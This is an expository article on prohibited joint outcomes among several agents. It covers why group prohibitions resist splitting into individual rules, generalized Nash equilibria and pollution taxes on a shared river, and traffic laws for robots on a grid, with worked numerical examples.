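# Specifying prohibited joint outcomes when several agents act together

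## What a prohibited joint outcome is and why it does not split into individual rules

A prohibited joint outcome is a result that must not occur and that arises from what several agents do together, at one moment or over time, rather than from any one agent alone. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, such as a robot, a firm, a car's driving software or a language model with tools. One household charging an electric car in the evening does not harm the local cable, but a whole street doing so can overload it. Research on such outcomes draws on game theory and on multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn from rewards how to act in a shared environment. Both fields face the practical difficulty of turning a prohibition on the group into something each individual can follow, since only individuals act.

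### Two robots at a doorway

Two robots approach a doorway from opposite sides, and only one can fit through at a time. Each robot can go or wait. A joint action is the list of what every agent does at one moment, and here there are four: both wait, only the left robot goes, only the right robot goes, or both go. The prohibition covers only the last. Going is harmless when the other robot waits, so neither robot has an action that is wrong in itself.

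*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses an abstract version of this case, in which two agents each pick 0 or 1 and only the pair (1,1) is unsafe. The case also arises with real robots. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) treats doorways, hallways and corridor intersections as a separate class of problem because general methods for steering several robots perform poorly there.

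The prohibited set contains the joint actions, states or courses of events that must not occur. The safe set contains all the other possible ones. In the doorway example, the prohibited set has one member and the safe set has three. One of the safe joint actions is "both wait", which leaves the robots facing each other for as long as they repeat it. *GameChat* (2025), a paper on robots that negotiate in words, describes the symmetric case, in which robots at equal distance and equal speed collide if both move and deadlock if neither does.

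A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines a joint policy as a set of policies, one for each agent. In its model, the agents choose at the same time, so neither robot sees the other's choice before making its own. In a Markov game, each agent picks an action at every time step, and the joint action and current state determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. In the doorway example, the state gives the robots' positions.

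Suppose each robot is self-interested and receives a reward of 2 for passing first, 1 for waiting while the other passes, 0 if both wait and −10 if they collide. A Nash equilibrium is a joint choice from which no agent gains by changing only its own part. "Left goes, right waits" is an equilibrium because the left robot's reward would fall from 2 to 0 if it waited, and the right robot's would fall from 1 to −10 if it went. The same is true with the roles reversed. "Both wait" is not an equilibrium, because either robot would gain by going. In the only other equilibrium, each robot goes with probability 2/13, so they collide on average in 4 of every 169 encounters, or about 2.4 per cent. A designer who wants a joint choice that is both safe and an equilibrium has to check each property separately, since neither guarantees the other.

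### Splitting the prohibition

A central controller that saw every proposed joint action could permit exactly the three safe ones, but it would need a working link to every agent at every step. *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes* (de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2021) gives cases where no such link exists: rescue teams in hostile terrain may be out of contact, and a local power cut can take down the network that a smart grid relies on. Size is also a problem, because the computation needed for one global safeguard grows exponentially with the number of variables, while a separate safeguard for each agent takes much less (*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2024).

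It is therefore appealing to split the joint prohibition into one rule per agent, chosen so that if all obey, the group never enters the prohibited set. A rule for robot *i* is a set Rᵢ of permitted actions. Each robot chooses freely within its own set, so the group can produce every combination in the product R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ, which Adalat and colleagues call a rectangle. The split is valid only if the whole rectangle lies inside the safe set. The same condition applies when robots choose at random. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), count a set of policies as safe only if every combination of actions that the agents might pick, however rarely, is safe.

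The doorway can be drawn as a grid of two rows and two columns, in which the three safe cells form an L. Individual rules can only permit a rectangle of cells, so they cannot permit exactly these three. The largest safe rectangle has two cells, which let one robot go or wait but require the other to wait. A more cautious method permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does. Adalat and colleagues show that this leaves only (0,0), where both robots wait and neither gets through. For either robot to get through, one has to commit to waiting, and the other's rule has to rely on that commitment.

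The loss grows quickly with the number of robots. Suppose ten robots are at the door and at most one may go at a time. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint actions, of which eleven are safe: the one in which all wait and the ten in which a single robot goes. If a split permitted both robot 3 and robot 7 to go, they could go at the same moment without either breaking its own rule. A valid split can therefore permit only one robot to go. The other nine must always wait, so the product loses nine of the eleven safe joint actions and keeps only "all wait" and "the permitted robot goes".

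Even if the limit is loosened so that up to three robots may go at once, a split keeps at most 8 of the 176 safe joint actions. For some prohibitions, a split leaves only one permitted joint action. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), mention a rule that an even number of agents must pick a given action. With ten agents and two actions each, 512 of the 1,024 joint actions comply. But any agent free to choose between its two actions could change the count from even to odd, so a valid split must fix every agent's action in advance.

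Letting rules depend on the state or the clock weakens this result but does not remove it. The ten robots can take turns, but each turn still permits only two joint actions, and a turn is wasted if its robot has not yet arrived. The rule "the nearer robot goes" fails when two robots are equally near, as in the symmetric case in *GameChat*. An external signal that every robot can see, such as a traffic light, breaks the tie.

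### What splitting costs

One drawback of splitting a joint rule into individual rules is that it removes some safe options. How much this matters depends on how often the agents get in each other's way, and the ten-robot figure describes the worst spot, the door itself. Melcer and colleagues measured the loss for two simulated robots on a grid, each with five possible actions. They began with a central shield, a component that checks proposed actions against a formal rule and replaces those that would break it. On average, it allowed 23.30 of the 25 joint actions. Splitting it into one shield per robot reduced that to 22.07, a loss of about 5 per cent. The individual shields were more conservative than the central one only when the robots were close together.

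Counting the options removed can also understate the loss, because the few removed may include the best one. In an abstract example from Adalat and colleagues, the team earns most from (1,0), which the cautious method removes. They warn that a large set of permitted actions can keep many low-value choices while excluding the high-value coordinated ones. In three of their six test environments, the joint rule they chose had no workable cautious split.

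The same loss occurs with shared resources. A planner can divide a limited supply among the agents before they start, so no agent has to ask the others for permission. But de Nijs and colleagues observe that this is when uncertainty is greatest. One agent may get a share it doesn't need while another goes short.

The other drawback is that some robots have to yield. The prohibition at the doorway treats the robots alike, but any split that lets a robot through has to favour one of them. With ten robots there are ten equally large splits, one for each possible favourite, and the prohibition gives no reason to prefer any of them. In the algorithm of Melcer and colleagues, one agent gets what they call "right of way", and the result depends on an arbitrary starting point and on the order in which the program considers the actions. That is harmless when one owner runs identical robots, but less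 so in *GameChat*'s example, where one robot is heading for a hospital and the other for a grocery store. Each robot's urgency is hidden from the other, and a priority fixed in advance cannot take account of it. Advance agreement on "who does what", as *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* puts it, is still often necessary for safety, but it is also a decision about whose interests come first, even where it looks like a technical step.

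### The forms a prohibition can take

"Never both go" is the simplest form. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) list several others for a single learning agent. Their formulas also apply to a group if the action is read as a joint action. Below, *s* is the state, *a* the joint action, *t* the time step and *P* the prohibited set.

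| Form | Notation | At the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Set of joint actions or states | (sₜ, aₜ) ∉ P for every t | The robots never both go |
| Threshold on a sum | Σᵢ cᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) ≤ L | The number of robots that go is at most 1 |
| Rule about sequences of events | ¬go₂ W clear₁ | Robot 2 does not go until robot 1 has cleared the door |
| Bound on probability | Pr(sₜ ∈ P for some t) ≤ δ | The chance of any collision in a shift is at most 1 in 100 |
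| Bound on expected accumulated cost | E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d | Collisions average at most 0.01 per shift |
| Ban on a kind of conduct | K(h) = 0, where K(h) = 1 if the history h contains the conduct | The robots make no pact to keep a third robot out |

A prohibited set of states is often too small as first written, because it omits states that are harmless in themselves but lead to harm on every path onward. Melcer and colleagues give the example of a car driving towards a cliff, which has to brake well before the edge. For robots with momentum, the designer must enlarge the prohibited set to include every combination of positions and speeds from which a collision is unavoidable.

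A threshold on a sum is a coupled constraint, meaning that whether it is met depends on several agents' choices at once. Firms that discharge into one river face such a limit. de Nijs and colleagues separate limits that apply afresh at each moment, such as the number of vehicles that fit on a stretch of road, from budgets that the agents use up over time, such as money for maintenance. They also distinguish hard limits, which must hold whatever happens, from soft limits, which need to hold only in expectation. The natural way to split a limit on a sum is to give each agent a share, with the shares adding up to no more than L. This works fairly well for electricity, but not for the doorway, where the limit is one whole robot and a robot cannot use a tenth of a passage.

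Rules about sequences are written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The W in the table means "weak until": the condition on its left holds until the one on its right comes true, or forever if it never does. For example, in one of Adalat and colleagues' test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs for the goal. The rule is that until the runner reaches the goal, it may be in or beyond a door only while it can still get back. Whether the runner may step forward therefore depends on what the two holders will do later, and its individual rule becomes useful only once they have promised to stay put.

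A bound on probability is easy to confuse with a bound on expected cost. If each step spent in a prohibited state costs 1, and later steps count as much as early ones, the expected total cost is at least as large as the probability of ever entering such a state. Wachi and colleagues cite this inequality as a way to replace the probability bound, which is hard to handle directly, with a stricter bound on cost. But teams with the same expected cost can differ greatly in how often they have collisions. A team that has no collisions in 99 shifts and 100 in the next averages one per shift, the same as a team that has one every shift. Kushwaha and colleagues report that expected cost is nonetheless the standard form in the field, largely because its theory is well developed.

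Tolerating some risk also changes which individual rules can satisfy a joint prohibition. Suppose the doorway rule allows a collision in 1 per cent of encounters. Then each robot can follow the same private rule, "go with probability one tenth", with neither having priority, and the two go together with probability one hundredth. However, both robots wait 81 per cent of the times they choose, and over a hundred independent encounters with one such choice in each, the chance of at least one collision is about 63 per cent.

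A ban on conduct differs from all of these because it does not prohibit the outcome itself. For example, a law may forbid rival sellers to agree on a price. Two markets can end up with the same high price, but only sellers who agreed on it have broken the law. Such a ban splits easily into individual rules, since an agreement takes at least two parties and each can refuse on its own. But even if every agent obeys, the harmful result may still occur by another route.

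### Who could have prevented it

The statement that no single agent causes a joint outcome can mean two different things. It may mean that each agent's action was necessary for the harm but not sufficient for it. When two robots collide, for example, either could have prevented the collision by waiting. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes the same pattern with capabilities. One agent holds capability u₁, another holds u₂, and a forbidden capability *f* becomes available only when both are present. Inspecting either agent alone would not reveal that the pair can reach *f*, though removing either u₁ or u₂ would prevent it.

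Spera also examined 900 records of software carrying out tasks with several tools, and found that 42.6 per cent contained a step that needed more than one thing at once. The figure shows how common the pattern is in systems built from parts, but does not measure how often it leads to harm. Spera acknowledges that the underlying logic is not new, since security researchers have studied for decades how permissions that are harmless separately can combine into a breach.

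The other meaning is that no agent could have prevented the harm by holding back alone. When three of the ten robots go, for example, two would still have met in the doorway if any one of them had waited. This holds for the 968 of the 1,013 prohibited joint actions in which three or more robots go. In the other 45, exactly two go, and either could have averted the harm by waiting. If an agent counts as responsible only when the harm would not have happened without it, no robot is responsible in any of the 968 cases, so researchers have had to devise finer tests.

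As the number of robots grows, incentives change along with responsibility. Suppose a jam at the door lowers every robot's payoff by 10, whether or not it went, and pushing forward raises a robot's own payoff by 2. With two robots, both going is not a Nash equilibrium, because each gets −8 and either could get 0 by holding back and preventing the jam. With ten robots, all going is an equilibrium. Each still gets −8, but a robot that held back alone would get −10, because the jam would happen anyway. All ten would be better off if they all waited. Self-interest is therefore enough to keep two robots from jamming the door, but it can keep a larger group in the prohibited set. If all ten robots are going, nine have to hold back before the joint action is safe, so the jam still happens after the first eight do.

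## Three firms under one pollution limit on a river

A pollution limit, unlike a doorway, can be divided into shares of any size, but it does not determine how large each firm's share should be. Economists faced this problem in the 1950s, when they extended the Nash equilibrium to cases where one agent's choice changes what another agent is allowed to do.

In some games, the options open to each player depend on what the others choose, rather than being fixed as in an ordinary game. Such a game is in generalized Nash equilibrium when no player can gain by switching alone to another option open to it. According to *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Facchinei and Kanzow, 2007), Gérard Debreu introduced the idea in 1952 as a "social equilibrium". Two years later, he and Kenneth Arrow used it to prove that an economy of producers and consumers can reach equilibrium. They needed it because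 what a household can afford depends on prices, which depend on other people's choices. In *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, Rosen (1965) then studied games in which every player's constraints may depend on every player's choice, and showed that an equilibrium exists.

### Two players and a total of 1

Facchinei and Kanzow begin with a two-player example. Player 1 picks a number x₁ and loses (x₁ − 1)², so it prefers x₁ = 1. Player 2 picks x₂ and loses (x₂ − ½)², so it prefers x₂ = ½. These values add up to 1½, but the shared limit is x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.

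Suppose the players are at (0.9, 0.1). Player 1 would like slightly more, but any increase breaks the limit, and any decrease moves it further from its preferred value of 1. Player 2 can't do better by changing its own amount either, so the pair is a generalized Nash equilibrium. The same is true of (0.6, 0.4) and every other pair (a, 1 − a) with a between ½ and 1. (If a were below ½, player 2 would have more than it wants and would cut back on its own.) The prohibition therefore fixes the total but not how the players divide it.

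Rosen's method chooses among these points by comparing how much each player would gain per unit if the limit were slightly looser. This rate is the player's Lagrange multiplier, or shadow price. At (a, 1 − a), it is 2(1 − a) for player 1 and 2a − 1 for player 2. At (0.9, 0.1), the rates are 0.2 and 0.8, so if the players could trade, player 2 would pay up to 0.8 per unit for room that player 1 values at 0.2. In the simplest form of normalized equilibrium, the players' multipliers are equal. Here that happens only at (3/4, 1/4), where both are ½.

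The normalized equilibrium depends on the scale of each player's loss function. If player 2's loss doubles to 2(x₂ − ½)², player 2 still wants ½ and makes the same choice in every situation, so the full set of equilibria doesn't change. But player 2's multiplier doubles, which moves the normalized equilibrium to (2/3, 1/3). Rosen's full definition allows for this by giving each player a positive weight rⱼ and requiring player j's multiplier to equal λ/rⱼ, with the same λ for every player. A player with a larger weight bears a smaller share of the burden. In this example, every equilibrium except the two end points is the normalized equilibrium for some choice of weights.

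Equal multipliers therefore have a definite meaning when all payoffs are in the same unit, such as money, but mean much less for two robots whose designers chose their reward scales independently. Facchinei and Kanzow call normalized equilibria "more socially stable" than the others. However, Ba and Pang (2018), in *Exact Penalization of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, grant that such equilibria are easier to compute but see no clear general advantage in them.

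### The river without a limit

The standard numerical example has three firms along a river. Berridge and Krawczyk, in *Relaxation Algorithms in Finding Nash Equilibria*, a working paper from 1997, solve it in full. Firm j chooses an output xⱼ and earns the profit

φⱼ = [3 − 0.01(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − c₁ⱼ − c₂ⱼxⱼ] xⱼ.

The first two terms in the brackets are the market price, which falls as total output rises. The other two are the firm's cost per unit. Each unit of firm j's output releases eⱼ units of pollutant, and a coefficient for each firm and monitoring station gives how much of it reaches that station.

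| Constant | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic cost per unit, c₁ⱼ | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Rise in unit cost with output, c₂ⱼ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Emission per unit, eⱼ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Coefficient to station 1 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Coefficient to station 2 | 4.583 | 6.250 | 3.750 |

A local authority states the prohibition: neither station may read above 100. Multiplying emission by coefficient gives the two readings.

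Station 1: 3.25x₁ + 1.25x₂ + 4.125x₃ ≤ 100

Station 2: 2.29x₁ + 1.56x₂ + 2.81x₃ ≤ 100

Suppose first that the authority does nothing. Each firm expands until one more unit would add nothing to its profit. For firm 1, this first-order condition is 2.90 − 0.01(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 0.03x₁ = 0. The conditions for the other two firms have the same form, but each uses its own output in the last term and replaces 2.90 and 0.03 with 2.88 and 0.11 for firm 2, and with 2.85 and 0.03 for firm 3. Solving the three equations together gives outputs of about 55.4, 14.9 and 53.7. The reading is about 420 at station 1, more than four times the limit, and about 301 at station 2.

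Firm 1 alone accounts for 180 of the 420 and firm 3 for 221, so either would break the limit even if the other two shut down. Firm 2 could not, because with the river to itself it would stop at 24 units, which gives a reading of 30. The case therefore illustrates a shared limit more than a purely joint cause like the one in the doorway example.

### The river with the limit

Under the limit, the normalized equilibrium with equal weights has outputs of 21.15, 16.03 and 2.72 and profits of 48.42, 26.92 and 6.60. Station 1 reads exactly 100 and station 2 reads 81.17, so station 2's limit has no effect.

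Firm 3 almost stops producing because it has the highest pollution reading per unit of output and the highest basic cost, which make it the cheapest place to cut. Firm 2, the cleanest of the three at station 1, produces slightly more than before, and its profit doubles from about 13.3 because the price rises from 1.76 to 2.60 as total output falls from 124 to 40. Customers pay for much of the clean-up through the higher price, and part of what they pay goes to firm 2.

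The normalized equilibrium divides the limit among the firms almost as profitably as possible. If the three merged and maximized their joint profit under the same limit, they would earn about 82.2, compared with 81.9 at the normalized equilibrium. But many other divisions are also generalized equilibria. For example, firm 1 could produce 30.8 units and use up the whole limit while the others produce nothing. Neither of the others could then start producing without breaking the limit, and firm 1 would have no reason to produce less. An authority that announced only the limit could get this outcome simply because firm 1 started first.

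### A tax that replaces the limit

In this literature, a price on pollution makes a firm that cares only about its own profit respond to the limit. At the normalized equilibrium, one more unit of output would add 1.867 to firm 1's profit and 3.25 to the reading at station 1, which is about 0.574 of profit per unit of pollution. The ratio is also about 0.574 for firm 2 (0.718/1.25) and firm 3 (2.369/4.125). This shared ratio is the common Lagrange multiplier. Berridge and Krawczyk print 0.5774, which does not satisfy the first-order conditions at their own solution, though the difference is too small to matter much.

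The simplest way to use the number is to charge firms 0.574 for every unit of their pollution that reaches station 1. Each firm then maximizes its profit minus the charge, with no pollution limit in its problem. The only equilibrium of this new game is the normalized one, so the firms still meet the limit. They pay 57.4 of their combined profit of 81.9 in charges, and firm 3 keeps only 0.15 of its 6.60. The authority could return the money in sums that do not depend on output, which would leave the firms' incentives unchanged.

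Berridge and Krawczyk propose a gentler approach, a tax of λ × max(0, reading − 100). It is due only when the reading is above the limit, and at the equilibrium nobody pays. Each firm owes the tax on the whole excess, whoever caused it. This gives every firm the full incentive to prevent the last unit of excess, though it may look unfair.

They state that the equilibrium of the taxed game is the normalized equilibrium of the original one. That is one equilibrium, but there are others. The tax has a kink at 100, because an extra unit of pollution costs λ while one unit less saves nothing. At the limit, a firm therefore has no reason to change its output if its marginal profit per unit of pollution is between 0 and λ. With λ at its exact value of 0.5744, outputs of (20.95, 17.50, 2.43) pass this test for all three firms. Firm 2 produces more than in the normalized equilibrium, which lowers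 the price slightly, so the other two are willing to produce a little less. Berridge and Krawczyk report that the kink made a direct numerical check difficult, and they relied on graphs that vary one firm's output at a time. Such graphs can confirm that a point is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one.

### Why a higher penalty settles less

At λ = 0.5744, the extra equilibria lie near the normalized one. They spread out when the penalty rises to 1. Outputs of (5.58, 16, 15) also give a reading of 100, with marginal profits per unit of pollution of 0.73, 0.60 and 0.49. These are all below 1, so no firm wants to expand, and above 0, so none wants to shrink. Firm 3 earns 35.0 instead of 6.6, and firm 1 earns 13.8 instead of 48.4.

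The two-player example has the same structure, and Ba and Pang work through it with a penalty of ρ for each unit above the limit. Their conditions imply that the players exceed the limit when ρ is below ½. At exactly ½, the only equilibrium is (3/4, 1/4). At 0.6, player 1 can end up anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8, and at 1 or above, the penalized game has every generalized equilibrium of the original game. This suits Ba and Pang, who want a penalized game with exactly the same equilibria as the constrained one, but it is a drawback for a regulator who wants one particular outcome.

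A penalty equal to the multiplier is right only under the conditions used to calculate the multiplier. Suppose demand grows, so that the 3 in the profit formula becomes 3.3. With the tax still at 0.574, the firms find it worth paying, and the reading climbs to about 144. A penalty of 1 would have held it at 100. The authority has to choose between a low penalty, which nearly determines who produces what but fails to hold the limit if the authority's estimates are off, and a high penalty, which protects the limit but leaves each firm's share of production to history or bargaining. Where the prohibited outcome is very dangerous, the high penalty seems the better choice, perhaps with a separate rule about shares.

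Uncertainty about the river has a similar effect. In a dry summer, the same discharge might produce readings 20 per cent higher. To stay below 100 even then, the authority would have to aim for 83.3 in normal conditions, which requires a flat charge of about 0.604. Firm 1 would still produce 19.4 units and firm 2 about 16.1, but firm 3 would be down to 0.07. Cuts by firm 3, which already produces the least, would provide about two thirds of the safety margin.

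### Who carries the burden

A regulator can decide this more deliberately by using Rosen's weights. *The invisible polluter* (Contreras, Krawczyk and Zuccollo, 2008) describes them as a political instrument for distributing responsibility for a shared limit. A firm with weight rⱼ faces a penalty of λ/rⱼ.

Small changes in the weights can have large effects. If firm 3 has a weight of 1.25 and the others stay at 1, firm 3 pays a fifth less per unit of pollution than they do. The common λ then has to rise from 0.574 to 0.661 to keep the reading at 100, and firm 3's profit more than triples.

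| Situation | Outputs of firms 1, 2, 3 | Profits of firms 1, 2, 3 | Station 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 55.4, 14.9, 53.7 | 61.3, 13.3, 57.6 | 420 |
| Limit, equal weights | 21.1, 16.0, 2.7 | 48.4, 26.9, 6.6 | 100 |
| Limit, weight 1.25 for firm 3 | 12.5, 15.3, 9.8 | 30.0, 26.6, 23.2 | 100 |
| Penalty of 1, one possible result | 5.6, 16.0, 15.0 | 13.8, 27.4, 35.0 | 100 |

Profits are shown before any charge. The outcomes in the last three rows all comply with the prohibition, so if the authority's two stations reported only whether the limit holds, the authority could not tell which of the three had occurred.

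Boucekkine, Krawczyk and Vallée (2008), in *Towards an understanding of tradeoffs between regional wealth …*, apply the method to Belgium, where Flanders and Wallonia would share one national emission limit. Flanders used about 61 per cent of the country's energy around 2000 and Wallonia 33 per cent. In their simplest model, easing Flanders' responsibility raises the common shadow price, so Wallonia has to use less energy. They expect any split of responsibility, which the model sets with a weight, to be politically contentious, especially between regions that differ ethnically, and they doubt that a planner could impose the most efficient one.

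The burden also falls on people outside the game. Contreras and colleagues model two electricity companies under an annual emission cap of 2.19 million pounds. Without the cap, the companies emit 4.63 million pounds. With equal weights, the cap raises the weekday price at two of the three places in the network from $25 to $28.2 per megawatt-hour. The weekday profit of the company with the older, dirtier generator rises from $4.57 million to $6.89 million a year. As on the river, limiting pollution also restricts supply, which can benefit some producers.

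### Can a firm know what it is allowed to do?

The economist Tatsuro Ichiishi objected in 1983 that a model of this kind "is not a game", in an argument that Facchinei and Kanzow quote. Each firm must know what the other two have chosen before it can know which outputs are open to it. If all three choose at the same moment, none of them can know its own options. Ichiishi concluded that the model was a "pseudo-game", useful only as a mathematical tool for proving that equilibria exist.

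Suppose each firm assumes that the other two are idle. Firms 1 and 3 produce as much as they think the limit allows, which is 30.8 and 24.2 units respectively. Firm 2 produces its preferred 24 units. Each firm has obeyed the limit as far as it could tell, but the reading at station 1 is 230.

Facchinei and Kanzow give three replies. The model can describe and explain outcomes even if it leaves out how the players reach them. It can also serve as a design tool for setting taxes, rules and protocols. And one can imagine other forms of play in which some mechanism ensures the constraints hold even though the players do not cooperate. Their example of design comes from telephone cables, where internet signals in neighbouring wires interfere with each other. Each wire is meant to use as little power as possible while reaching a target speed, and the power it needs depends on the power in the other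 wires. A single operator calculates the equilibrium and sets all the power levels, so there are no separate players who have to guess each other's choices.

The second reply is the most convincing for the river. A tax removes Ichiishi's difficulty because it permits every output at a price, so a firm can always work out its options. But the limit is then no longer strictly a prohibition, because a firm that guesses wrongly about the others can push the reading above 100 and only has to pay the tax. Fixed quotas for each firm would also meet the objection, and would hold the limit whatever the others did, though they have the usual drawback that the joint rule must be split in advance.

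### Finding the equilibrium

Berridge and Krawczyk compute the river equilibrium with a function named after Hukukane Nikaido and Kazuo Isoda. Take the current outputs x and some proposed outputs y. For each firm, calculate how much its profit would change if it alone moved from its part of x to its part of y, and add up the changes:

Ψ(x, y) = Σⱼ [φⱼ(yⱼ, others as in x) − φⱼ(x)].

If no y within the limit makes this sum positive, x is a normalized equilibrium. Otherwise the program finds the y that makes the sum largest and moves x part of the way towards it. Starting from zero output and moving halfway each time, the program reaches (9.68, 8.59, 1.90) after one step, (20.03, 15.73, 2.93) after five and (21.14, 16.03, 2.73) after twenty. The method avoids the reading of 230 because the proposed outputs must satisfy the limit jointly, but this also requires someone to know all three profit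 functions and choose y for everyone.

With a flat charge, the firms could find the same point by themselves. If each firm repeatedly picks its best output given what the others produced last time, their outputs settle, because no firm changes its output by more than a quarter of a unit for each unit that another firm changes. The authority does not need to know the profit functions. It can raise the charge while the reading is above 100 and lower it while the reading is below. Near the equilibrium, each extra 0.01 on the charge lowers the reading by about 5.6. Some methods for training robot teams adjust a multiplier in much the same way. However, the limit may be broken, possibly for a long time, during these adjustments.

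A limit that does not constrain firms in a single period may constrain them when they plan ahead. Berridge and Krawczyk let the firms invest in capacity over two periods and raised the limits to 424 and 304, just above the readings of 420 and 301 that the firms reach in a single period without any limit. The limit at station 2 then constrained the firms when they valued the next period at 95 per cent or more of the present one. Berridge and Krawczyk suggest that an authority may need to watch firms more strictly when the future matters more to them.

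### Several limits, and limits with awkward shapes

With more than one limit, the way an authority adds up its fines matters. Ba and Pang give a case with two players who each choose a number up to 4 and want it to be as large as possible. There are three limits: x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2 and 2x₂ − x₁ ≤ 2. Each player pays a fine of ρ for every unit by which any of the limits is exceeded. At (2, 2) the players are at double the first limit and exactly at the other two. If player 1 cuts back a little, the excess over the first limit shrinks by the size of the cut, but the third limit is now exceeded by that same amount. Player 1 pays the same total fine and has a smaller number, so it has no reason to cut back, and the same is true of player 2. (2, 2) therefore remains an equilibrium for any ρ above 1, however large.

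Ba and Pang fix this by basing the fine on the square root of the sum of the squared excesses. At (2, 2), a small cut by player 1 then lowers the fine, and for any ρ above 1 the players end up within all three limits. Without the square root, the fine is so mild near the limit that the players always exceed it by 1/(2ρ).

The theory of normalized equilibria also requires the safe set to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two safe joint choices is also safe. Facchinei and Kanzow regard this as a strong condition, likely to hold in practice only when the shared limits are linear, as they are on the river. Even with convex sets, an equilibrium can be hard to find. The problem is PPAD-complete for concave games in general, so a fast method for it would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found one.

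Harms that are joint in the full sense often break the convexity condition. Suppose two firms release effluents that are harmless separately but react to form a poison, in an amount equal to x₁ × x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the firms' outputs. If the limit is 16, the pairs (10, 0) and (0, 10) are both safe, but their average, (5, 5), produces 25, which exceeds the limit. Suppose also that each firm would like to produce 10, and its loss is the square of the difference between its output and 10. An equilibrium still exists, but equal multipliers no longer identify a unique one, because (4, 4), (2, 8) and (8, 2) all have them. The multiplier is 2 at (2, 8) and (8, 2). If the authority charges each firm 2 per unit of poison, each firm's best output is 10 minus the other's. Every pair that adds up to 10 is then an equilibrium, including (5, 5), which breaks the limit.

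## Traffic rules for robots on a shared grid

A charge suits the river because a reading just above the limit does only slightly more harm than one just below it. But two robots either collide or they don't, so it makes more sense to rule out collisions beforehand. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) develops a way to do this that the pair first proposed in 1992. A social law restricts each agent's actions in advance so that agents can plan separately without getting in each other's way. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of a path, no two meet head-on, and they need no controller or negotiation.

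The proposal grew out of a Stanford project that planned to fill a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could foresee how all the robots would interact, and robots would come and go. Without common rules, a central arbiter might be overwhelmed by requests, or the robots might have to negotiate at every step.

In the model, *m* robots move on an *n* by *n* grid. At each time step, a robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring point. Two robots on the same point count as a collision, so the prohibited set contains every arrangement where this happens. A law against all movement would prevent collisions but would be useless, so Shoham and Tennenholtz also require that each robot can reach any assigned destination reasonably quickly.

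Prohibiting two robots from occupying the same point is a proxy for prohibiting physical crashes. Combrink, Roselli and Fabian (2026), in *The Cost of Classical Multi-Agent Path Finding*, calculate when this proxy is adequate for round robots on a square grid. If one robot moves into a point as another leaves it at a right angle, they touch unless each robot's radius is at most about 35 per cent of the distance between points. Larger robots can crash this way without occupying the same point, so the crash falls outside the prohibited set as written.

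### From one loop to one-way lanes

Traffic Law 1 assumes that robots have no sensors. Every robot must keep moving along one fixed loop, which climbs the right-hand column and then snakes back down through the rest of the grid, passing through every point. All robots advance one point per step, so the gaps between them never change and no two can meet. Each robot eventually reaches every destination, but reaching the point just behind it takes almost a full loop, or 9,999 steps on a 100 by 100 grid. The law permits exactly one move at each point, so robots have nothing to decide.

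Traffic Law 2 assumes that a robot can detect others one point away, and that the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of *n*. The law lays a coarse network of one-way lanes over the grid. Horizontal lanes alternate between right and left, and vertical lanes between down and up. At a junction, the first robot to arrive goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on the vertical lane does. The lanes enclose squares of 2*m* by 2*m* points, and a robot leaves the lanes only to enter the square that contains its destination.

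Inside a square, robots enter along the bottom row, wait at its right-hand end, and then cross to the top left corner by any shortest path. Each step goes up or left and brings the robot one step closer to the corner. A robot that starts across earlier is therefore always nearer the corner than one that starts later, whatever turns they take, so the two can never be on the same point. If ten robots are crossing and each can go either up or left, all 1,024 joint moves are safe. At the doorway, individual rules for ten robots allowed only two of the eleven safe joint actions. The difference is that the law for the square controls when robots start, which makes their later choices independent.

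If a robot alone on the grid could make a trip in *t* steps, Traffic Law 2 lets it finish in about *t* + 2*n*. The extra 2*n* is almost entirely the wait at the end of the bottom row, which gives other robots time to reach their destinations. With 100 robots on a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 points, a trip of 10,000 steps takes about 30,000, compared with up to 100 million under Traffic Law 1. The delay is proportionally larger for short trips, because even a trip of ten steps includes a wait of 20,000. The wait saves energy rather than time, since a waiting robot can switch off its engine, and the model counts a restart as more than an ordinary step. If a restart counts as only one and a half ordinary steps, the designer can drop the wait, and a trip takes about 1.5*t*.

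For larger numbers of robots, Shoham and Tennenholtz treat the whole grid as one such square. Any robot can then reach any destination within 4*n* steps, without sensors and without ever having to stop. However, robots lose some freedom in planning, since one with several destinations may not be able to reach them all in one crossing and then has to go round again.

### How hard it is to find a law

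Shoham and Tennenholtz define a social law as a set of pairs (*a*, φ), with at most one pair for each action *a*. The law forbids *a* in every state where the condition φ holds. Traffic Law 1, for example, includes the pair ("move left", "the robot is on an odd row"). The same pairs apply to every agent.

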